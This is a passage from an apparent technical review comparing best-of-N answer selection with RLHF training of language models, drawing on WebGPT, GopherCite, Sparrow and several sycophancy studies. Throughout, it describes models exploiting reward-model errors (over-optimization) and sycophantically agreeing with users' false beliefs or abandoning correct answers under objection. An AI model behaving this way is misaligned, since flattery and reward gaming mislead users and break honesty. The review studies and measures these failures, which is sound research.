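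If the two methods give similar quality at the same reward, they differ in practice in how much reward each can reach and how much compute that takes. Selection avoids a training run, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. PPO can optimize the reward much further, and with an earlier reward model it went too far. As the penalty on divergence weakened, labelers' preference for PPO's summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of people's choices. The most heavily optimized model had a divergence of about 250 nats. By the standard formula, selection would need roughly 10¹⁰⁹ candidates to reach that divergence. The largest pool the team tried had 2,048 candidates, which corresponds to 6.6 nats.

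### What RL leaves for selection to improve

The WebGPT result suggests that RL and selection partly substitute for each other. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tested this with DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and supports each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it.

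The starting model was trained on answers that raters had approved. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and used it for both selection and RL. The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains mostly short factual questions, while ELI5 questions call for explanations.

| Questions | Model | First answer | Selected answer |
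|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Starting model | 50.4% | 80.0% (best of 64) |
| Natural Questions | After RL | 60.9% | 74.8% (best of 64) |
| ELI5 | Starting model | 36.4% | 57.9% (best of 64) |
| ELI5 | After RL | 46.3% | 66.9% (best of 16) |

In the first-answer column, both models used the same inference computation, and RL led by about ten percentage points on both question sets. Computation was also equal for the selected answers on Natural Questions, where the starting model did better. On ELI5, RL's selected answers led even though the starting model had four times as many candidates. This may slightly overstate RL's lead, because the team chose 16 candidates for RL after seeing that this number worked best, but RL also led on ELI5 at every pool size they tried. With only 115 and 121 questions in the two sets, each figure has a 90% margin of error of six to eight points, so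 the differences between selected answers could be due to chance.

Selection alone did better than RL alone by 19 points on Natural Questions and 12 on ELI5. As in WebGPT, this advantage required generating 64 answers instead of one.

On Natural Questions, selection raised the starting model's score by 30 points but the RL model's by only 14. Menick and colleagues suggest that RL had made the answers less varied, which makes a large pool less useful. They also note that RL training used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions and may have adapted the model to those at the expense of short factual ones. The second explanation would account for RL's better results on ELI5, but the team did not test it by training a model on a different mixture of questions.

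As the pool of candidates grew on ELI5, raters found fewer of the RL model's selected answers plausible. Lower variety alone can't explain this decline, because nearly identical candidates would make selection useless but not harmful. A likelier cause is that training and selection exploited the same errors in the reward model. RL's advantage on ELI5 almost disappeared when both models used 64 candidates and raters compared their answers with top-rated Reddit answers. Raters preferred the RL model's answer 42.9% of the time, against 41.7% for the starting model.

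The summarization study points to another reason why selection may achieve less after RL. Labelers comparing two summaries by the same 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with one another 70.8% of the time before RL and 60.4% (give or take about six points) afterwards. The reward model's agreement with labelers fell similarly, from 69.7% to 62.3%. People seem to have found the RL model's summaries harder to tell apart in quality, and a selector can gain little by choosing between answers that people rate almost equally.

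Menick and colleagues found diminishing returns from selecting among more samples, even without RL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) found best-of-N a strong but compute-intensive competitor in dialogue and summarization, and its performance levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples.

### Preference and rule-following in Sparrow

Sparrow, another DeepMind system, gained from using reward models both in training and to select answers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. They trained one reward model to predict which reply people would prefer and another to estimate whether the assistant had broken a given rule.

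For each message, the full system writes four replies without searching the web. It also runs two searches and writes four more replies from the results. The reward models score all eight, and the system shows the highest-scoring reply. Selection therefore also determines whether the user receives an answer with evidence from the web.

The researchers tested the prompted Chinchilla model, a version fine-tuned on approved dialogues, and a version trained with RL, each with and without selection from eight replies. To measure preference, they had raters choose between a system's reply and replies from two prompted baselines, one that always searched and one that never did. To measure rule-following, they gave other participants one rule and asked them to try to make the system break it in conversation.

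Selection raised the preference rate for all three models. Glaese and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning and RL with reducing rule violations. RL combined with selection gave the best results on both measures, breaking the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations. Inference computation is equal when the three models are compared at the same number of replies, but not when a model is compared with and without the full selection step, because that sets eight replies against one or two. Even without the full step, the RL condition used the reward models to choose between a reply with evidence and one without.

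The effect of RL depended heavily on what it rewarded. In a separate test without web evidence or selection, RL on preference alone made replies much more popular but increased rule violations. Rewarding rule-following and including hostile conversations in the training data each reduced violations. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate, and people still clearly preferred the replies to those of the prompted model. Each system in this test wrote one reply, so inference computation was equal.

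Sparrow can't show whether a reward model enforces rules better in training than at delivery, because the two uses combined the scores differently. For selection, the score of a reply was

$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where *r* is the preference score, *r̄* its average on held-out data, and *q<sub>i</sub>* the estimated probability that the reply respects rule *i*. Suppose one reply has a 99% chance of respecting each of the 23 rules. A second reply is the same except that it has a 90% chance of breaking one rule. The 23rd root dilutes that one bad result, so the second reply's rule factor is only about 9% lower. If the first reply has an average preference score, the second wins with a preference score just 0.22 points higher.

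RL instead used the mean of the rule scores, and rescaled the preference and rule rewards by their respective standard deviations before adding them. If the mean rule score typically varied by 0.02, the same probable violation would lower the rule reward by almost two standard deviations, enough to outweigh a large advantage in preference. The different formulas may therefore explain part of RL's stronger effect on rule-following. Practice may also have contributed, since RL training included hostile conversations like those in the test.

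Neither method helped with every rule. Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters' well-being. They add that many of the people who supplied preferences had never done the rule-checking task and may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke rules.

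Sparrow gained more than WebGPT from combining the methods. One possible reason is that half of Sparrow's candidate replies use web evidence and half don't, which guarantees some variety however uniform RL has made the model. GopherCite similarly cycles through different search results when writing candidates. In WebGPT, the model chose its own searches and links, so RL could reduce the variety of its sources as well as its wording. None of the three teams tested this explanation.

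### Declining to answer

A system that uses a reward model at inference can also decline to answer when the score is low. Menick and colleagues set a minimum score, below which GopherCite replied "I don't know". When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions were plausible and supported, up from 80% when it answered every question. On ELI5 the share rose from 67% to more than 80%. The reward model's score was a better guide to when to decline than the probability either language model assigned to its own answer.

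A developer could do this without selecting among several answers, because it takes only one answer and one score. GopherCite's reward model had one-fortieth as many parameters as the model that wrote the answers, so scoring a single answer would add little computation. A system that uses its reward model only in training has no such score when it responds, although it can learn to express doubt.

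The threshold only helps with faults the reward model can detect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's best-of-16 answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters had approved answers supported by a quotation, but a quotation from an advertisement or a novel can support a false claim.

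WebGPT's best-of-64 answers were true 75% of the time on the same benchmark. Its labelers had also rated how trustworthy the sources were, which may have helped, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of those ratings. Using a reward model to select answers at inference can't explain the gap, because both systems did so.

### When a program checks the answer

In programming and some mathematics, a developer can replace the learned reward model with an exact checker, such as a set of tests that the code must pass. Researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, to measure what selection can then achieve. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, which can only rise as *k* grows. A system that can run the checker at inference can find a correct attempt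 and return it, so more candidates never make its answers worse.

A learned scorer gives no such guarantee, as tests by Huang and colleagues showed. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to choose between solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and also found that accuracy eventually fell when the pool of solutions became very large. Neither result is a comparison of selection with RL, and in both cases selection used far more inference computation than generating a single answer.

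Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured how RL affects repeated sampling when the checker is exact. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, on competition problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several solutions to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One version rewarded the fraction of tests a solution passed, while another gave a reward only for passing all of them.

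| Model | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| RL, fraction of tests | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| RL, all tests or nothing | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

Within each column, the models use the same amount of inference computation. With one attempt, RL that rewarded the fraction of tests passed raised success by about five points on both benchmarks. With 128 attempts, the model scored 2.5 and 1.7 points higher before RL than after it. Bagirov and colleagues also found that the trained model concentrated more of its probability on a few continuations. They conclude that RL made the model more likely to produce some solutions it had sampled inconsistently, while other correct solutions became almost impossible to sample.

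Training with the all-or-nothing reward more than halved single-attempt success on CodeContests, even though the reward came from the same tests. This supports the WebGPT team's point that RL is sensitive to how developers set it up. Selection with those tests needs no training, so a badly shaped reward can't damage the model's weights.

A 128-attempt score describes what users would receive only if the tests exist when they make a request. Someone who asks for a short program rarely supplies a complete set of tests. Without one, the system must either deliver a single unchecked attempt or use a learned reward model to choose among several, and that model will sometimes pick a wrong program even when a correct one is among them. For a single unchecked attempt, the model trained on the fraction of tests was clearly better.

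### New solutions or likelier ones

Results like these are part of a dispute that Yue and colleagues began in 2025. According to Bagirov and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL with exact checkers on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL improved the first attempt, but the models from before RL solved more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues inferred that RL often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. On this view, RL mostly raises the probability of solutions the starting model could already find, and repeated sampling with a checker would find them without training.

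Both effects can occur at once, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average chance of solving a problem at least once is 11% with one attempt and 96% with 128. RL then raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The average rises to 30% with one attempt but falls to 56% with 128, because the model now rarely solves the second problem.

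Curves that cross like this don't rule out RL adding some solutions. If RL raised the success rate on a third problem from one in a million to 10%, 128 attempts would almost always solve it after training and almost never before. An average over many problems would hide this gain if RL made a larger number of other problems harder. Settling the question requires results for individual problems, including those the starting model never solved.

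Even then, the answer depends on how many attempts count as enough, since the starting model gives almost any solution some tiny probability. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is of no practical use to a user.

Other researchers disagree about why the loss occurs. Bagirov and colleagues cite one group that attributes it to a lack of variety in the training problems and another that blames the updates that reinforce successful attempts. If either group is right, the narrowing comes from a particular way of training, and developers might be able to avoid it. Bagirov and colleagues support this possibility by showing that an objective that rewards the best of several attempts improved results by up to 3.7 percentage points over the other methods they tested.

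Checking only the final answer can also make repeated sampling seem more effective than it is. If the answer is a single digit, 128 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one. Counting such a problem as solved overstates what the starting model can do, and the error grows with the number of attempts. Programs that must pass many tests are much harder to guess.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) counted wrong final answers and faulty reasoning separately when they tested reranking and RL on mathematics problems. They found that methods with similar rates of wrong answers could differ greatly in how often they reached a correct answer through faulty steps. A student who asks for help with a method needs correct steps as well as a correct result, but a checker that evaluates only the result cannot select for correct steps or reward them in training.

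## Measured effects on agreement with the user, length and variety

Two systems may get the same ratings for overall quality even though one agrees with more of its users' mistakes, writes longer answers, or gives everybody nearly the same reply. One study of agreement with users used the same reward model for both selection and training.

### The Claude 2 reward model, used both ways

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants and then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train one of them, Claude 2. That reward model had learned about helpfulness from human comparisons and about harmlessness from an AI system's comparisons. The team tracked three behaviours:

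- **Feedback sycophancy:** the assistant comments more favourably on an argument when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- **Answer sycophancy:** the assistant's accuracy on factual questions changes when the user adds a tentative opinion about the answer.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the assistant repeats the error, although it can name the right poet when asked.

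To test selection, the team drew 32 answers to each prompt from a helpful-only version of the older Claude 1.3 and had the reward model pick one from pools of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the pools grew. To test training, the team measured the same behaviours during the RL run that produced Claude 2, and found that feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose.

Mimicry therefore moved in opposite directions under the same reward model. But the two tests began from different models and used the reward model on different prompts, so they don't establish that selection reduces mimicry and training increases it. In selection, the reward model scored answers to the test prompts themselves, so it could reward a correct attribution directly. In training, it scored answers to Anthropic's own mixture of RL prompts, and the poem test measured what carried over. If agreement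 scored well on those prompts, the model could have learned to agree about poems too, even if the reward model would have ranked a correction of the poet's name first. The amount of optimization may also have differed, since best-of-32 moves at most 2.5 nats from its starting model and an RL run can go much further.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its RL run began, so earlier training had contributed to the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues argue that RL should have removed it if the reward model strongly penalized sycophancy, but it remained after RL.

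The researchers also inserted a short exchange before each conversation the reward model scored. In it, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. A developer who uses a reward model to select answers at inference could make this change without retraining anything.

### Coverage and scoring errors on hard misconceptions

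A harder test used 266 common misconceptions, which the team sorted into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. They instructed the helpful-only model to agree with the user and drew 4,096 answers for each misconception. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model still reduced sycophancy, but about 75% of the answers selected for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when one was available, the figure would have been about 25%.

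The ideal judge fails only when the pool contains no truthful answer, so about 25 percentage points of the failures come from poor coverage. A truthful answer that appears once in 1,000 draws would be in a pool of 4,096 about 98% of the time, so the model must have produced truthful answers even more rarely in these cases. The other 50 points come from the reward model, which gave a sycophantic answer the top score even though the pool contained a truthful one. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the team had told the model to be sycophantic.

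The team also compared pairs of answers, and the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but it scored lower for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Both kinds of correction were true, so much of the 95% figure reflects a preference for explanation over a bare statement. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive because the team had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 candidates.

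Crowd-workers, who had no internet access, showed a similar weakness. Five of them judged each pair, and they chose the correction that came with an explanation less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so personal flattery can't explain their choices. More comparisons from people in the same position may therefore not fix the reward model.

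### Testing the tilt before optimizing

Shapira and colleagues measured whether a reward model favours agreement on a given prompt, then tested whether this predicts the effect of selection. They used factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and conversations in which the user responds to the assistant's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The reward gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and a positive gap means the reward model favours agreement.

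The reward favoured agreement with the user on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger model within this range did not prevent the bias.

The team then applied best-of-N to a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive reward gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The gap did not guarantee this result, because it is an average over answers that another model was instructed to write, while selection depends on the highest scores among the answers a model gives without such instructions. A developer could use the same procedure to find which kinds of request need a smaller N or a different scorer.

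To test the effect of training, the team compared the fine-tuned model with a public version further trained with PPO and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence about the reward gap, because the reward used in that PPO run may not match any of the three reward models in the test. The method also does not show whether the reward models responded to agreement or to style. The team did not control for tone or length, and answers written under an instruction to support the user may sound warmer or more confident.

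Agreement could increase after PPO even though most prompts had a reward gap against it, because the overall effect depends on the size of the changes as well as the number of prompts. For example, if optimization raised agreement by 10 percentage points on 35% of prompts and lowered it by 5 points on the other 65%, agreement would rise by 0.25 points overall.

### How labelers' choices enter the reward

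Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to the comparisons that train the reward model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one and average the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{labelers choose the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{labelers choose the correcting answer})}\right]$$

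If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the reward gap equals *B*. Labelers who choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair would produce a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. The reward model would have reproduced their preferences without error.

Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. For that case, the team proved that the gap is at least

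$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities for these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the correction is 0.22. A bias equivalent to choosing agreement about 56% of the time would then be enough to guarantee a tilt.

Knowing how often agreement wins is not enough to predict the gap. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but *B* is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Very light training would reduce agreement slightly, but selection could increase it because most agreeing answers score higher than every correction. If half the starting model's answers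 agree, best-of-2 would return an agreeing answer about 70% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. Labellers may like answers that seem supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that matches it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The team states this as a conjecture and does not test it.

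Preference data suggests that people favour answers that agree with them, but the bias looks modest. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data for 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

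In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) object that agreement is often the right response, such as when a user states a true fact. They therefore used a language model to grade both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
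|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd-workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the pairs where agreement differed, compared with about 52% in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. It didn't disappear where the user was wrong, but its size varied widely between datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but less often by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

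If most of the users in a reward model's training data are right, the model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest balancing valid and invalid claims in the data before training. They did not train a model on the three datasets to test whether this happens.

### Changing only the reward

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reward on training than the Claude 2 and PPO comparisons did, because they kept the starting model, prompts and algorithm fixed. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO, and a language model assigned the rewards using a written grading guide. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or supportiveness, one guide emphasized the value and a paired guide favoured its opposite.

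Another language model wrote the guides from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but some guides described a value in ways that rewarded sycophancy. The guide for social harmony favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasizing guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposing guides and 37.9% with a neutral guide. The average difference within pairs grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. At the end, the models trained with the emphasizing guides agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts for all 20 values.

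This is good evidence that a flawed reward can make a trained model more sycophantic, and that the effect grows with optimization pressure. The test questions were separate from the training prompts, so the behaviour transferred. But the effect was small, even though the team chose values that were likely to cause it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment used a prompted judge, so it doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary reward model would learn from human comparisons.

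### A penalty that works for training but not for selection

If a reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps the ideal result of RLHF from being more sycophantic than the starting model. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, it is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agreeing}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correcting}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}\right)$$

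where each average covers the starting model's answers of that kind. The team proved that, among all results that satisfy this limit, the penalized one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result.

In the earlier example, half the answers agree with a false belief. Every correction scores 1, while nine-tenths of the agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining tenth score 4. Training with β = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 70%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.85 points, which brings agreement back to 50%.

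The same penalty would not affect best-of-N. It would lower the highest-scoring agreeing answers from 4 to 3.15, still far above the corrections, so the ranking would stay the same and best-of-16 would still return an agreeing answer 56% of the time. A penalty of slightly more than 3 points would rank every correction above every agreeing answer, and best-of-16 would almost never return an agreeing answer. A developer who uses one reward model in both ways therefore has to set the penalty separately for each use.

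A penalty for agreeing with the user can make selection less sycophantic if it is the right size. Shapira and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward had this effect on best-of-N. Whether the penalty is used in selection or in training, it needs a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, even when that agreement is only implied. Optimization can then exploit the detector's errors as well as the reward model's.

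### Sycophancy that precedes the reward model

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, and OpenAI also pointed to preference signals when it explained the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Two studies from late 2026 tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy in open models after each stage of training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model adopts the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. ELEPHANT measures behaviours in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's framing of a problem. Higher percentages in the table mean more sycophancy.

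| Benchmark | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
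| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before it, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the score they would have afterward. That figure understates the effect of the later stages on the Perez benchmark, because a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50%. After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later score when both scores are measured from 50%. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final stage of RL with rewards that a program can verify, so learned human preferences can't be its direct cause.

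Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that activate a pattern inside the model associated with sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly per example as preference data did, and supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples. But in all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected answers did, so the preference data also pushed toward sycophancy.

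Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five families. Some prompts included someone's claim about the answer. In other tests, the user objected only after the model had answered.

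Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give way to an objection came mostly from later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually kept a correct answer, while every later version abandoned it more often. This change was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

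Yao and colleagues also show why the rate of changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the model's initial lead for its own answer. Training after the pretraining stage multiplied this lead, measured in log-odds, by between about 2 and 20. Later models therefore changed fewer answers when the claim was in the prompt, although many gave the claim at least as much weight as earlier models did. They were also harder to correct when their own answers were wrong.

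These studies weaken the claim that reward models are the main origin of sycophancy, at least in small open models, but they don't rule out that reward models make it worse. The preference stages that Yang and colleagues examined used direct preference optimization or a related method, which don't use RL against a separate reward model. Some of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had themselves had preference training, so a reward model's bias could have entered through that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

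For a developer, the origin of sycophancy matters less than how the reward model affects it. A reward model used for selection can only choose among answers the starting model produces, so it is limited by what that model learned. If the starting model accepts a mistaken objection in 99.9% of its answers, a pool of 16 will contain an answer that rejects the objection less than 2% of the time, and better fine-tuning data would help more than a better reward model. In training, a reward that favours correcting the user can reinforce even rare answers that do so, but only if it is strong enough to overcome what the model learned earlier.

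Text that a system adds to the prompt can also affect agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. That is more than twice the difference in their training experiment, although the two experiments used different models. Adding the profile changed no weights, so a developer could reverse the effect by removing it from requests that call for correction.

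### Longer answers

A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will lengthen what users receive under either method. By the covariance identities described earlier, the size of the change depends on how closely length and score go together among the starting model's answers. If both follow a joint normal distribution, the calculation becomes simple. Any method that reweights answers by score alone changes the average length by

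$$\rho \times (\text{standard deviation of length}) \times (\text{gain in reward, in standard deviations})$$

where ρ is the correlation between length and score. For the same gain in reward, selection and ideal RLHF therefore lengthen answers equally.

RLHF can raise reward further than selecting from a practical number of candidates can. Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, and the correlation ρ between reward and length is 0.5. Best-of-4 raises reward by about 1.03 standard deviations and gives answers averaging 231 words. Best-of-64 raises it by 2.34 and gives an average of 270. A gain of five standard deviations would bring the average to 350 words. Selection would need about two million candidates to achieve that gain, while ideal RLHF would achieve it at a divergence of 12.5 nats from the starting model, about as far as the largest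 WebGPT model moved in its RL run.

A real training run can also go beyond the range where this calculation holds. In the PPO experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, answers grew towards the maximum length the system allowed. Selection can't go that far in one request, because it can't return an answer longer than the longest in its pool.

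A preference for length may not always be harmful, but it makes sycophancy harder to measure. In the Claude 2 test, sycophantic answers nearly always outscored bare corrections but usually lost to corrections with an explanation. A bias towards longer answers could have contributed to both results by lowering the scores of short corrections and raising those of full ones. In Shapira and colleagues' published sample pair, about whether muscle turns into fat, the correction is longer than the sycophantic answer. If that was typical of their data, a reward model's preference for length would have hidden some of its preference for agreement. Comparing answers of equal length could separate the two preferences.

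### Variety across requests and within a pool

Suppose many people ask an assistant to name a new bakery. Variety across requests means that different people receive different names, while variety within a pool means that the candidates for a single request differ, which gives a selector something to choose from. A system can have a lot of one kind of variety and little of the other.

Selection at inference doesn't change how varied the model's candidate answers are, but users see only the selected answers, which vary less across requests. If a model is equally likely to suggest any of 1,000 names and the reward model gives each name a different score, two customers receive the same name 0.1% of the time without selection. The chance rises to about 0.8% with best-of-16 and about 3.2% with best-of-64. When N is much smaller than the number of names, best-of-N multiplies the chance of a match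 by about N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2.

Training changes the model itself, so it can reduce both kinds of variety. This is a disadvantage for a developer who wants to add selection later, and it may explain why, on short factual questions, selection helped GopherCite less after RL.

In theory, ideal RLHF can preserve more variety than ordinary selection when two answers are almost equally good. Suppose two names are equally likely at first and score 1.00 and 1.01. Best-of-4 delivers the higher-scoring name 94% of the time, because only the order of the scores matters. The tilted distribution for ideal RLHF with β = 0.1 delivers it 52.5% of the time, because the difference in score is tiny. Soft selection would also preserve variety in this case.

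In practice, training with PPO can reduce variety more than the ideal calculation predicts, because PPO repeatedly reinforces whichever good answers it happens to sample. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF produced less varied answers than supervised fine-tuning but performed better on prompts unlike those in training.

Training stages other than RLHF also narrow a model's answers. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2's lead for its favoured option grew after every stage, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, and a larger lead means less variety in the pool of sampled answers. In the released models, the median probability of the favoured option was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the models' accuracy. If a model gives its favoured option a probability of 0.5, a pool of 16 answers almost always contains another option.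 At 0.99, only 15% of pools do. If the favoured option is wrong in that case, most pools contain no correct answer for a selector to choose, however accurate its reward model is. These figures come from single-letter answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same letter may still vary its wording or reasoning.

### Unfamiliar prompts

The two methods also rely on different kinds of generalization when a request is unlike the training prompts. With selection at inference, the response depends on whether the reward model still scores answers accurately, while after RLHF it depends on whether the behaviour the language model learned from other prompts suits the new request.

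Both good and bad behaviour learned in training can carry over to new prompts. Kirk and colleagues found an advantage for RLHF on unfamiliar prompts, while the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained also agreed inappropriately with users on new questions. A reward model used at inference could filter out such an error if it scores the candidate answers correctly and at least one of them is free of the error.

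## Experiments that train a model to imitate the selected answers

Most comparisons between selection and RLHF change two things at once. RLHF uses the reward model during training instead of at inference, and it aims for the tilted distribution instead of the best-of-N distribution. Distilling best-of-N comes closer to changing only the first, because it trains the model toward roughly the same distribution that selection produces. If the trained model's single answer is as good as the selected one, selection's advantage lies in its target distribution, and a developer can get it without generating N answers per request. If the single answer is worse, training has failed to reproduce some of the benefit of selection.

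In the three-answer example, a model that perfectly imitated best-of-4 would match its average quality of 0.75 while sampling one answer instead of four, but it would also give the flattering answer just as often.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring of N answers to each of many prompts. Meta did this repeatedly for Llama 2. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model's answers would follow exactly the best-of-N distribution.

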